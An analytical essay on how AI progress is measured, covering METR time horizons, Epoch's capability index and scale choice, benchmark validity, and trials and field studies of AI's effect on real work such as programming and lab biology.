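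Naam extrapolated the horizons behind those two multiples from the index scores of newer models. The last 80% horizon that METR measured, for Mythos Preview, was about 4 hours, or 27 times the Google figure and 15 times the OpenAI one. The gap is smaller still at 50%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and, TechRadar reports, 35% of those that would take a person four to eight hours. A curve of METR's type through those two points crosses 80% at about 16 minutes and 50% at a little over two hours, which is about a seventh of the 16 hours that METR gave as a minimum for Mythos Preview.

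These comparisons are rough because they involve different AI models and different ways of estimating task length. Naam notes that forecasters already expected a gap of up to tenfold, because someone who knows the field works much faster than METR's contractors. That could explain the gap at 50% success but not all of the gap at 80%, so success probably also declines more gradually with task length on real tasks than on METR's.

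### How accurate the human times are

Witkin's second complaint is that METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. METR's description partly supports him, since there were only about four attempts per task and most of the people had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The effect on METR's results depends on whether these people's times were too long or too short, and there are reasons to suspect both.

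METR thinks the times are probably too long, because the people it hired had much less background than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would need less time, so a horizon based on that person's times would be shorter.

Dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect. If only the quickest and most able people finish a hard task, their average time understates how long a typical professional would take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. For Opus 4.6, that would mean roughly 15 to 18 hours instead of 12. The reanalysis was posted under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, and AI wrote almost all of its code.

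METR's intervals also treat the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error would matter far more. If the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than they should have been by the typical difference between individuals, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 would be about 5 or 28 hours.

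The estimated pace of growth changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler points out that the pace would be wrong too if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for long tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy ones. Testing this would take data that METR hasn't published.

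Few groups besides METR produce comparable measurements, so there are few outside checks on its results. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) reports that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in an audit of the evidence on AI progress trace back to METR's time-horizon tests. These 52 results use the same tasks and human completion times, so an error in either would affect all of them.

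### Tasks outside software

A deeper objection is that human time may be the wrong measure of difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised how carefully METR had built its tasks but called the chart's premise flawed. In his later article, he gives the example of a model with a 16-hour horizon that may still be unable to watch a two-hour film nobody has seen before and discuss the plot sensibly.

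The film doesn't contradict METR's results, since METR says its horizons apply to its own kinds of task. Within those kinds, Nguyen and Fithian found that human time strongly predicts difficulty overall, apart from the flat stretch. The example is more of a problem for anyone who treats a horizon as a measure of AI's general ability.

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Cheng estimated time horizons for other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Much of their data was less reliable than METR's own. They found similar exponential growth in these domains but very different horizons, and METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. In tests of video understanding, the time humans needed for a task was only weakly related to AI success, and Kwa and Cheng doubted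 that the measure was sound there.

The horizon can be almost meaningless when success depends only weakly on task length. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions about one-minute videos and 50% about two-hour ones, so its 50% horizon is two hours. If a new version correctly answers 55% of the questions about two-hour videos, the fitted curve crosses 50% at about 21 hours. With a β of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the same five-point gain would move a two-hour horizon to only about two and a half hours.

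Paid work may have the same problem. Nguyen and Fithian report that *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from across the labour market and found that human time poorly predicted AI's success. Some tasks in these fields may still be consistently harder for AI than others, but analysts would need something other than human time to predict which ones. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that this could be true of robotics, where a task that takes a person seconds can be very hard for a machine.

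## Which claims survive a change of scale

Epoch AI's general index and METR's time horizon are the two best-known charts of AI progress. The best score on the index rises in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon, plotted in hours, rises more and more steeply. Both charts show newer models doing better than older ones, but whether progress appears to be speeding up depends largely on the scale.

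### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale only ranks things. An interval scale also lets one compare differences. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so it makes sense to call one amount twice another.

A rise from 20°C to 40°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. But Celsius is an interval scale, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. On the Kelvin scale, a ratio scale that starts at absolute zero, the two temperatures are 293 and 283, so the warmer one is only about 3.5% hotter.

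Exam marks are harder to classify. They form a ratio scale when they count correct answers, since 16 correct answers are twice as many as 8, but they may be only ordinal as a measure of how much mathematics a pupil knows. Suppose an exam has ten easy questions and ten hard ones, and Ana gets 5 marks, Ben 10 and Cara 15. Ben is 5 marks from each of the others, but he may be a week's study ahead of Ana and a year's study behind Cara. If the examiner added 20 more easy questions, the marks might become 15, 30 and 35. The order would stay the same, but Ben would seem much closer to Cara than to Ana.

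Benchmark scores have the same limits as exam scores. They can be good evidence that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

### Why direction survives and acceleration may not

Suppose the best model scores 1, 2 and 3 in successive years. One analyst converts the scores to another scale by taking their exponentials, and a second does so by taking their square roots.

| | Score | Exponential | Square root |
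|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.41 |
| Year 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 1.73 |
| First gain | 1 | 4.7 | 0.41 |
| Second gain | 1 | 12.7 | 0.32 |

All three columns rise because both conversions always turn a higher score into a higher number. But progress is steady in the first column, speeds up in the second and slows down in the third.

The general rule follows from calculus. Let x be the original score, which changes over time, and let f be a smooth, order-preserving conversion, so that its slope f′ is positive. On the new scale:

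rate = f′(x) · x′

acceleration = f″(x) · (x′)² + f′(x) · x″

Converting the score doesn't change the sign of the rate, so it can't turn progress into decline. But it adds a term to the acceleration that depends on how the conversion curves. If the original score rises at a constant rate, x″ is 0, and whether progress seems to speed up or slow down depends only on that curve. Anyone who claims that AI capability is accelerating therefore needs a reason to prefer one scale to another.

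### The same models on two charts

Ho and colleagues found a conversion between the two charts. They took the models that METR had tested, used about 60% of them to fit a formula, and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

C is a model's capability on their original index, before Epoch rescaled it. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Applied to four leading models, it gives these values:

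| Model | Capability | Converted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

The index rose by 0.47 in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, then by 0.37 in the nearly eight months between o1 and GPT-5, so progress on the index slowed. When the same test results for the same models are expressed in minutes, the first gain is 38 and the second is 135, so progress in minutes sped up.

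Some critics conclude that the two charts show much the same trend on different scales. Epoch AI's own figures fit that view. When the current index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a steady 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months. Similarly, the percentage of METR's tasks that the best models complete has risen in fairly straight lines, by about 6 percentage points for each doubling of the horizon.

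The critics also suggest that the curve may be exponential because the time a person needs for a task multiplies with each step up in difficulty. If each step doubles the time, a model that climbs one step every four months has a horizon that doubles every four months, even though its ability grows at a constant rate. In that case, the curve wouldn't be evidence that AI ability is growing exponentially.

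METR's time-horizon estimate rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If general capability were proportional to hours, the roughly ten weeks between those releases would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. Both estimates are very uncertain, but better measurements wouldn't remove this odd result, because when a quantity keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

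### When hours and money are the right units

Hours are a valid ratio scale for questions about how long tasks take, since an eight-hour task is eight times as long as a one-hour task. A manager who wants to know how long a task she can hand to an AI agent doesn't need a theory of intelligence. If the time horizon on her kind of work doubles every four months, it is growing exponentially in the unit she cares about. The objection applies only when someone concludes from this that AI is becoming exponentially more capable.

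In chess, a rating lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or masters, so rating points are a meaningful unit for predicting who will win. But a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 programming contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming, since a small, consistent advantage could produce the same record.

Money is a real unit too, because a dollar is worth the same at both ends of a revenue chart, but a total in dollars can still mislead. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Total revenue can accelerate because one company is catching up with another, even if models are not improving any faster.

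### What fixes the intervals of the index

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It cautions that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index. The critics accept this caveat but doubt that equal rises are equally impressive, because the intervals depend on a curve that Epoch chose.

That curve, called the link function, is the logistic function in Epoch's formula. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 73% and then to 95%. The two gains are almost equal in percentage points. The second gain in capability is about twice the first with the logistic function, and about six times the first with another S-shaped curve, based on the Cauchy distribution. The model improves both times on all three scales.

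The choice of curve probably matters less for the whole record than for one pair of scores. Replacing each model's index value with its rank discards the intervals between models, yet the ranks still correlate with the index values at about 0.97. But this doesn't prove that the intervals are right. A chart of ranks depends on how often companies release models. Ten small upgrades move it up ten places, while one large release that reaches the same final ability moves it up only one.

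A harder problem is that people write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. Suppose someone publishes a new benchmark every year, and the best model scores 20% on it at first and 80% a year later. If all these benchmarks have the same slope on the index, measured capability rises by the same amount every year, even if one year's benchmark covers a much wider range of difficulty than the next year's.

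Epoch's method can detect such differences because it estimates a slope for each benchmark, using models tested on more than one. Epoch AI explains that this estimate assumes all benchmarks follow the same logistic curve and differ only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

If all benchmarks had equal slopes, one more unit of capability would multiply the odds of success by the same number on every test, as one more point of chess rating does against every opponent. That would avoid part of this problem, but the real slopes differ a lot. ARC-AGI's slope is more than twice as steep as that of WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. Even with equal slopes, the scale would measure success at benchmark questions, and its relation to mathematics or programming in general would still be unknown.

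### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI argues in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that progress on its own index has accelerated. The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record on the index. Epoch fitted one straight line to the records, then two lines joined at the date that gave the best fit, which was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

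Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used measures that penalise the extra flexibility. One of them, the Akaike information criterion, favoured two lines by a factor of 13.5. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better on this criterion in 90% of the samples. The size and timing of the change were much less certain. The 90% intervals ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

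A sudden break would be better evidence than a gradual curve, because a smooth change of scale doesn't remove it. The conversion multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number, f′(x), so their ratio stays the same. If the rate of progress doubled overnight on one scale, it would also double on any other scale related to it by a smooth conversion.

It is much less clear that the break was sudden. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. The best overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. But for each measure of progress, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, and a change of scale could straighten any of them.

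The two lines also cover different parts of the index. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. The record-setting non-reasoning models scored from about 126 to 138, and the reasoning models from about 137 to 162. The speed-up therefore depends on a point representing as much capability in the upper range as in the lower one. If a point above 138 represented only 43% as much capability as a point below it, the two groups would have improved at the same pace.

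Epoch checked its result against other measures. Growth in the time horizon and in a separate mathematics index also sped up, but growth in an index built from WeirdML didn't. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon first, so the speedup in that measure means its doubling time became shorter. Epoch's earlier analysis had put that change at 40%, starting in October 2024.

These results aren't fully independent. Both the general index and the time horizon join older, simpler tests to newer ones that need many steps. Small improvements in reliability make much more difference on tasks with many steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. METR's record bends upwards at roughly the point where models had mastered its single-step tasks. In the general index, benchmarks from 2024 or later have slopes about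 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning. Joining such different tests into one scale could itself produce a bend, and smooth conversions wouldn't remove it.

WeirdML has no such join, which fits the critics' explanation. Epoch suggests instead that companies haven't focused their training on the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

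Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data in which progress never sped up. It still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, which is another reason for caution. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. On the real data, the estimated speed-up was 1.95 times, just below their threshold of 2.

Epoch notes that the three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. The safest conclusion is that reasoning models improved faster on tests of that kind. The evidence for a general acceleration is weaker, because establishing one would require a wider range of tests and a reason to trust the scale's intervals.

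The same issue affects newer claims. Globaia reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The benchmark trend in that estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, so the doubts about the index's intervals apply to that part of the evidence. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

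### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers had a similar dispute about whether large models gain abilities abruptly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent if smaller models lacked them and larger ones had them. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero through several increases in model size and then rose sharply.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. As that probability rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a completely correct answer rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. If only completely correct answers earn credit, the score stays near zero and then climbs sharply, but if each digit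 earns credit, it rises steadily. Converting one score to the other preserves order, so both rise together, but whether there appears to be a jump depends on which score is used.

Later work suggested that scoring doesn't explain every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text during training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain level and then improved, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt identified another cause of apparent jumps. As they gave models practice on the kind of task in the test, the jumps gradually disappeared because smaller models began to succeed too.

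A sudden jump can still matter in practice. Someone who needs the exact sum can't use an answer with only nine of its ten digits correct, so the strict score is the right one for that person. But that score can't show that something sudden happened inside the model.

### When a newer model is worse at something

When there is only one ability to measure, changing the scale doesn't change whether it rose or fell. With several abilities, whether overall capability rose or fell can depend on how we choose to scale and combine the scores. For example, a new model might answer 60% of programming questions correctly, up from 50% for an old model, but only 88% of medical questions, down from 95%.

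With equal weights, the new model leads by 74% to 72.5%. If programming counts for less than about 41% of the total, the old model leads. The old model also leads, by 1.47 to 1.20, if the analyst keeps equal weights but averages the logarithms of the odds, as an index based on the logistic function might. On that scale, the fall in medical accuracy from 95% to 88% is large because the share of wrong answers more than doubled.

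The new model is better under every set of weights and every order-preserving scale only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. GPT-5 met that condition against GPT-4 in the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. Smaller updates often give a less clear result, even on a single index. The September data from Epoch AI contain several newer versions that score below older ones:

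| Older version | Index | Newer version | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 121.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | 143.0 |
| Grok 4.20 (February 2026) | 152.1 | Grok 4.3 Beta (April 2026) | 149.2 |

The 90% intervals overlap in every pair, so these falls may be due to chance, but they show that a later release date alone doesn't establish that a model is better. The direction is much clearer over longer periods. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, far outside GPT-4's uncertainty range.

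Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in 2023 that the June version of GPT-4 was much worse than the March version at telling whether a number was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the original test used only prime numbers. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. The score fell because the model's usual answer had changed, and the test hadn't shown that either version could identify primes. Apparent declines therefore need as much checking as apparent gains.

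Scoring abilities separately would help, but the data are sparse. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places models above every group of human test-takers on scientific knowledge and below human experts on abstract puzzles, so whether AI has overtaken experts overall depends on how one weights the two. The study is less useful for checking whether newer models have improved at everything. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, so its method assumes that each release in a model family is probably better than the last. The data can override that assumption, but where there are few scores, much of the estimated improvement comes from the assumption.

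### Whether rankings repeat on fresh tests

If a ranking reflects ability, it should reappear when researchers write new questions of the same kind. The classic check used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A neural network's success on it in 2012 set off the current wave of AI research (Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). By 2019 researchers had used the same test images for years, and many suspected that the best models had only become good at those particular pictures.

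Ben Recht and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. Improvements on the old test went with larger improvements on the new one, so the distances between scores changed as well as the scores themselves. The correction of FrontierMath raised scores but also left the rankings broadly the same.

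This may help explain why flawed benchmarks can still be useful. A researcher choosing between two methods needs to know which is better, and a test with inaccurate scores can still show which one is. Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine, he has studied both what went wrong with them and why they drove progress anyway.

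Language models are a harder case than ImageNet because the image models had mostly trained on the same pictures, whereas language models train on different data, and some have had far more practice at the kind of question in the test. Such practice isn't contamination, because it needn't include the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared openly available models and found that newer ones beat older ones trained with similar computing power. When every model got the same practice before the test, most of that advantage disappeared. Much of the apparent progress in method had been preparation for the test, though models trained with more computing power still did better.

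A rising score misleads about the direction of change when the newer model had an advantage that won't carry over to the work in question, such as more practice at the test format, access to the answers or a better harness. It also misleads when a gain in one ability hides a loss in another that matters more to the user. Evaluators can check for both problems by giving the old and new models the same preparation, running them under the same conditions on fresh questions, and reporting each ability separately. If the new model still leads, no choice of scale can reverse the result, although the size of the lead remains uncertain.

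## Whether test scores predict useful work

A newer model can beat an older one on fresh questions under equal conditions without being any more useful at work, though most people take "more capable" to mean more useful. Zhu predicted models' scores on benchmarks of professional tasks fairly well from their other scores, but this shows only that some tests predict others. To find out whether scores have criterion validity for work, meaning that they predict how well models do it, researchers have to measure that work and compare the results with the scores.

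### Why work differs from a test

A model could correct every faulty spreadsheet formula in a benchmark and still be little help with the other work involved in sorting out a travel budget. In the benchmark, a program compares the model's correction with a stored answer. An accountant sorting out the budget for her manager also has to find out which of three spreadsheets is current, ask a colleague why two totals differ, and produce something the manager will accept.

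A model can also be useful in a job it couldn't do alone. The accountant can give it the formulas, check its answers and do everything else herself. According to Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task. The model's usefulness then depends on the time it saves on that part and the time the worker spends explaining the task and checking the result, and benchmarks rarely record either.

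### Benchmarks made from paid work

Some benchmark makers have tried to make test scores better predict useful work by using real work as test material. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compared models' work on 220 of these tasks with a professional's, without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In later updated results, the top model's figure was about 74%.

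GDPval still leaves out much of what makes work difficult. The prompt contains all the context, the model can't ask questions, and no task depends on talking to other people or using a company's own software. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it did worse. The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so whether a model wins depends partly on who is judging.

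*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Most of the projects came from freelancers who had already completed them for clients. Half of the 240 had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

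In autumn 2025, AI matched professionals nearly half the time on one benchmark and almost never on the other. The difference probably comes more from the kind of work than from the standard, since both benchmarks count a result that equals the human's as a success. Mazeika and colleagues say that GDPval concentrates on tasks many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, while their own projects include much more design, audio and video.

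More recent GDPval results use a different scale. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives models chess-style ratings by comparing their work in pairs. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, give or take 26, so its lead of about ten points over the next two models could be due to chance. The scale is anchored to another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is fixed at 1,600. By the usual chess formula, judges would prefer Claude Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's about 82% of the time. These ratings don't show whether models have moved further ahead of professionals, because the scale has no human reference point.

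### Randomised trials

The most direct way to measure AI's usefulness is to allow its use at random. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), with 16 programmers who had worked on the projects in question for an average of five years. They randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The tools mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

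Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

METR had recently shown that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. METR (2025) says it worried that people would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools aren't useful in general. The two findings are compatible because a model can complete a self-contained task from scratch and still slow down someone who already knows the code and has to explain the problem and check the answer.

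METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

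METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. If AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, it saves 20 hours out of 100. If she keeps those four tasks out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will find no saving. This kind of trial becomes less reliable as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

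A trial in biology shows how much the setting can matter. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half could use leading AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The main outcome was completion of three central tasks, which 4 of 77 people in the AI group achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

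The trial had too few successes to show that AI was useless. The interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, they combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

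Novices have gained much more on computer-based biology tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory participants still had to handle equipment and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On one of the laboratory tasks, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

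### From more code to more software

Studies of software companies and public code can follow far more people, though without random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for review before adding them to the product. The data cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

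The average active programmer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was a 46% increase. This estimate is uncertain because programmers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

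The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs rose faster than the total. He et al. take this as evidence that programmers weren't gaming their pull request target, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but they didn't measure how much the extra code was worth.

Reviewers struggled to keep up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Programmers didn't undo a larger share of changes, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses many defects and later maintenance problems.

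*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public AI projects from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active accounts.

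Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed work beyond the review stage. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. The effect of all three kinds of tool together was much smaller at the later stages:

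| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a version of the software that its makers issue for use. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight, which is only an illustration, the formula for a stage is:

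output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. With code and effort both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26, because someone still has to review the changes and prepare the release.

Developers can publish more software without people using more of it. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps overall, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

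### Faster work and more valuable work

Even people who use AI every day give different answers about how much it helps, depending on the question. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. When it asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI, the median answer was three times as long. When it asked about the value of their work, the medians were between a factor of 1.4 and 2, depending on the wording. One of the value questions asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them.

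AI can increase the speed of work more than its value because it changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours a week on her usual work, which AI doesn't speed up, and 4 hours using AI to build an interactive chart that would take 120 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so by that measure she is 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent three weeks building the chart by hand. If the chart is worth twice as much as the usual work she could have done in those 4 hours, the value of her week has risen by only 10%.

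AI can also enable valuable work that nobody would otherwise have attempted, which a question about speed may not capture. METR considers value closer to what matters than speed, though harder for people to judge.

The median worker in the survey put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These answers are weak evidence of a real increase. In early 2025, the programmers in METR's trial believed that AI was helping them while it slowed them down. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

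### Whether tests overstate ability or workplaces hide it

Benchmarks may overstate what models can do. Or models may be about as good as their scores suggest, but slow adoption, human review and studies of outdated models hide it. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by giving a model the whole job and having people judge the result. If the work is poor, slow adoption and human review can't explain why.

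The Remote Labor Index did this, and its launch results support the first reading for the agents of October 2025. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's tasks also supports that reading for the models of late 2026, since none of the six met the standard for employees. The biology trial is harder to classify. Some participants failed because the models gave them wrong answers, but others may have failed because they didn't know what to ask or lacked practical skill.

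The software studies give more support to the second reading. AI tools clearly produce more code, and people can review and release only so much of it. But this evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly. If much of the extra code is poor, the increase would shrink before release even with unlimited reviewers.

The first METR trial and the biology trial both used models from 2025, so neither can show how much a model from late 2026 would help. That is a good reason to repeat the trials, but it isn't evidence that the results would be better.

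A stronger test of whether higher scores bring more useful work would change the model and keep everything else the same. He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three model releases from the effect of growing experience with AI, but their method failed its own check because it found an equally large effect for a made-up release in August 2025. Demirer and colleagues, however, found that gains in coding followed the timing of major model launches. This suggests that better models increase output, although companies often improve their tools at the same time.

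A randomised trial could give some workers this year's model and others last year's, with the same tools and reviewers. No one would have to work without AI, so the trial would avoid much of the selection bias that spoiled METR's second trial.

### Whether useful work is moving the same way

None of the field studies contradicts the claim that AI is improving. METR's first trial compared working with AI to working without it, and a tool that slows people down can still be better than the one it replaced. For the ten programmers who took part in both trials, METR's estimates moved from a slowdown towards a speed-up. Demirer and colleagues estimate that line-completing tools raised releases by 10% and interactive agents by 20%, so later tools seem to have helped more even at the last stage. Evaluators who compared agents on the Remote Labor Index with each other also found that they were improving,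 though nearly all of the agents' projects still failed.

The clearest exception is a comparison of two OpenAI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of its GDPval test. By the chess formula, judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra did better than Sol on tests of business workflows and professional documents. It took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol, so its lower rating may reflect less work per task rather than less ability. Either way, someone who wanted a finished report might have been better off with Sol.

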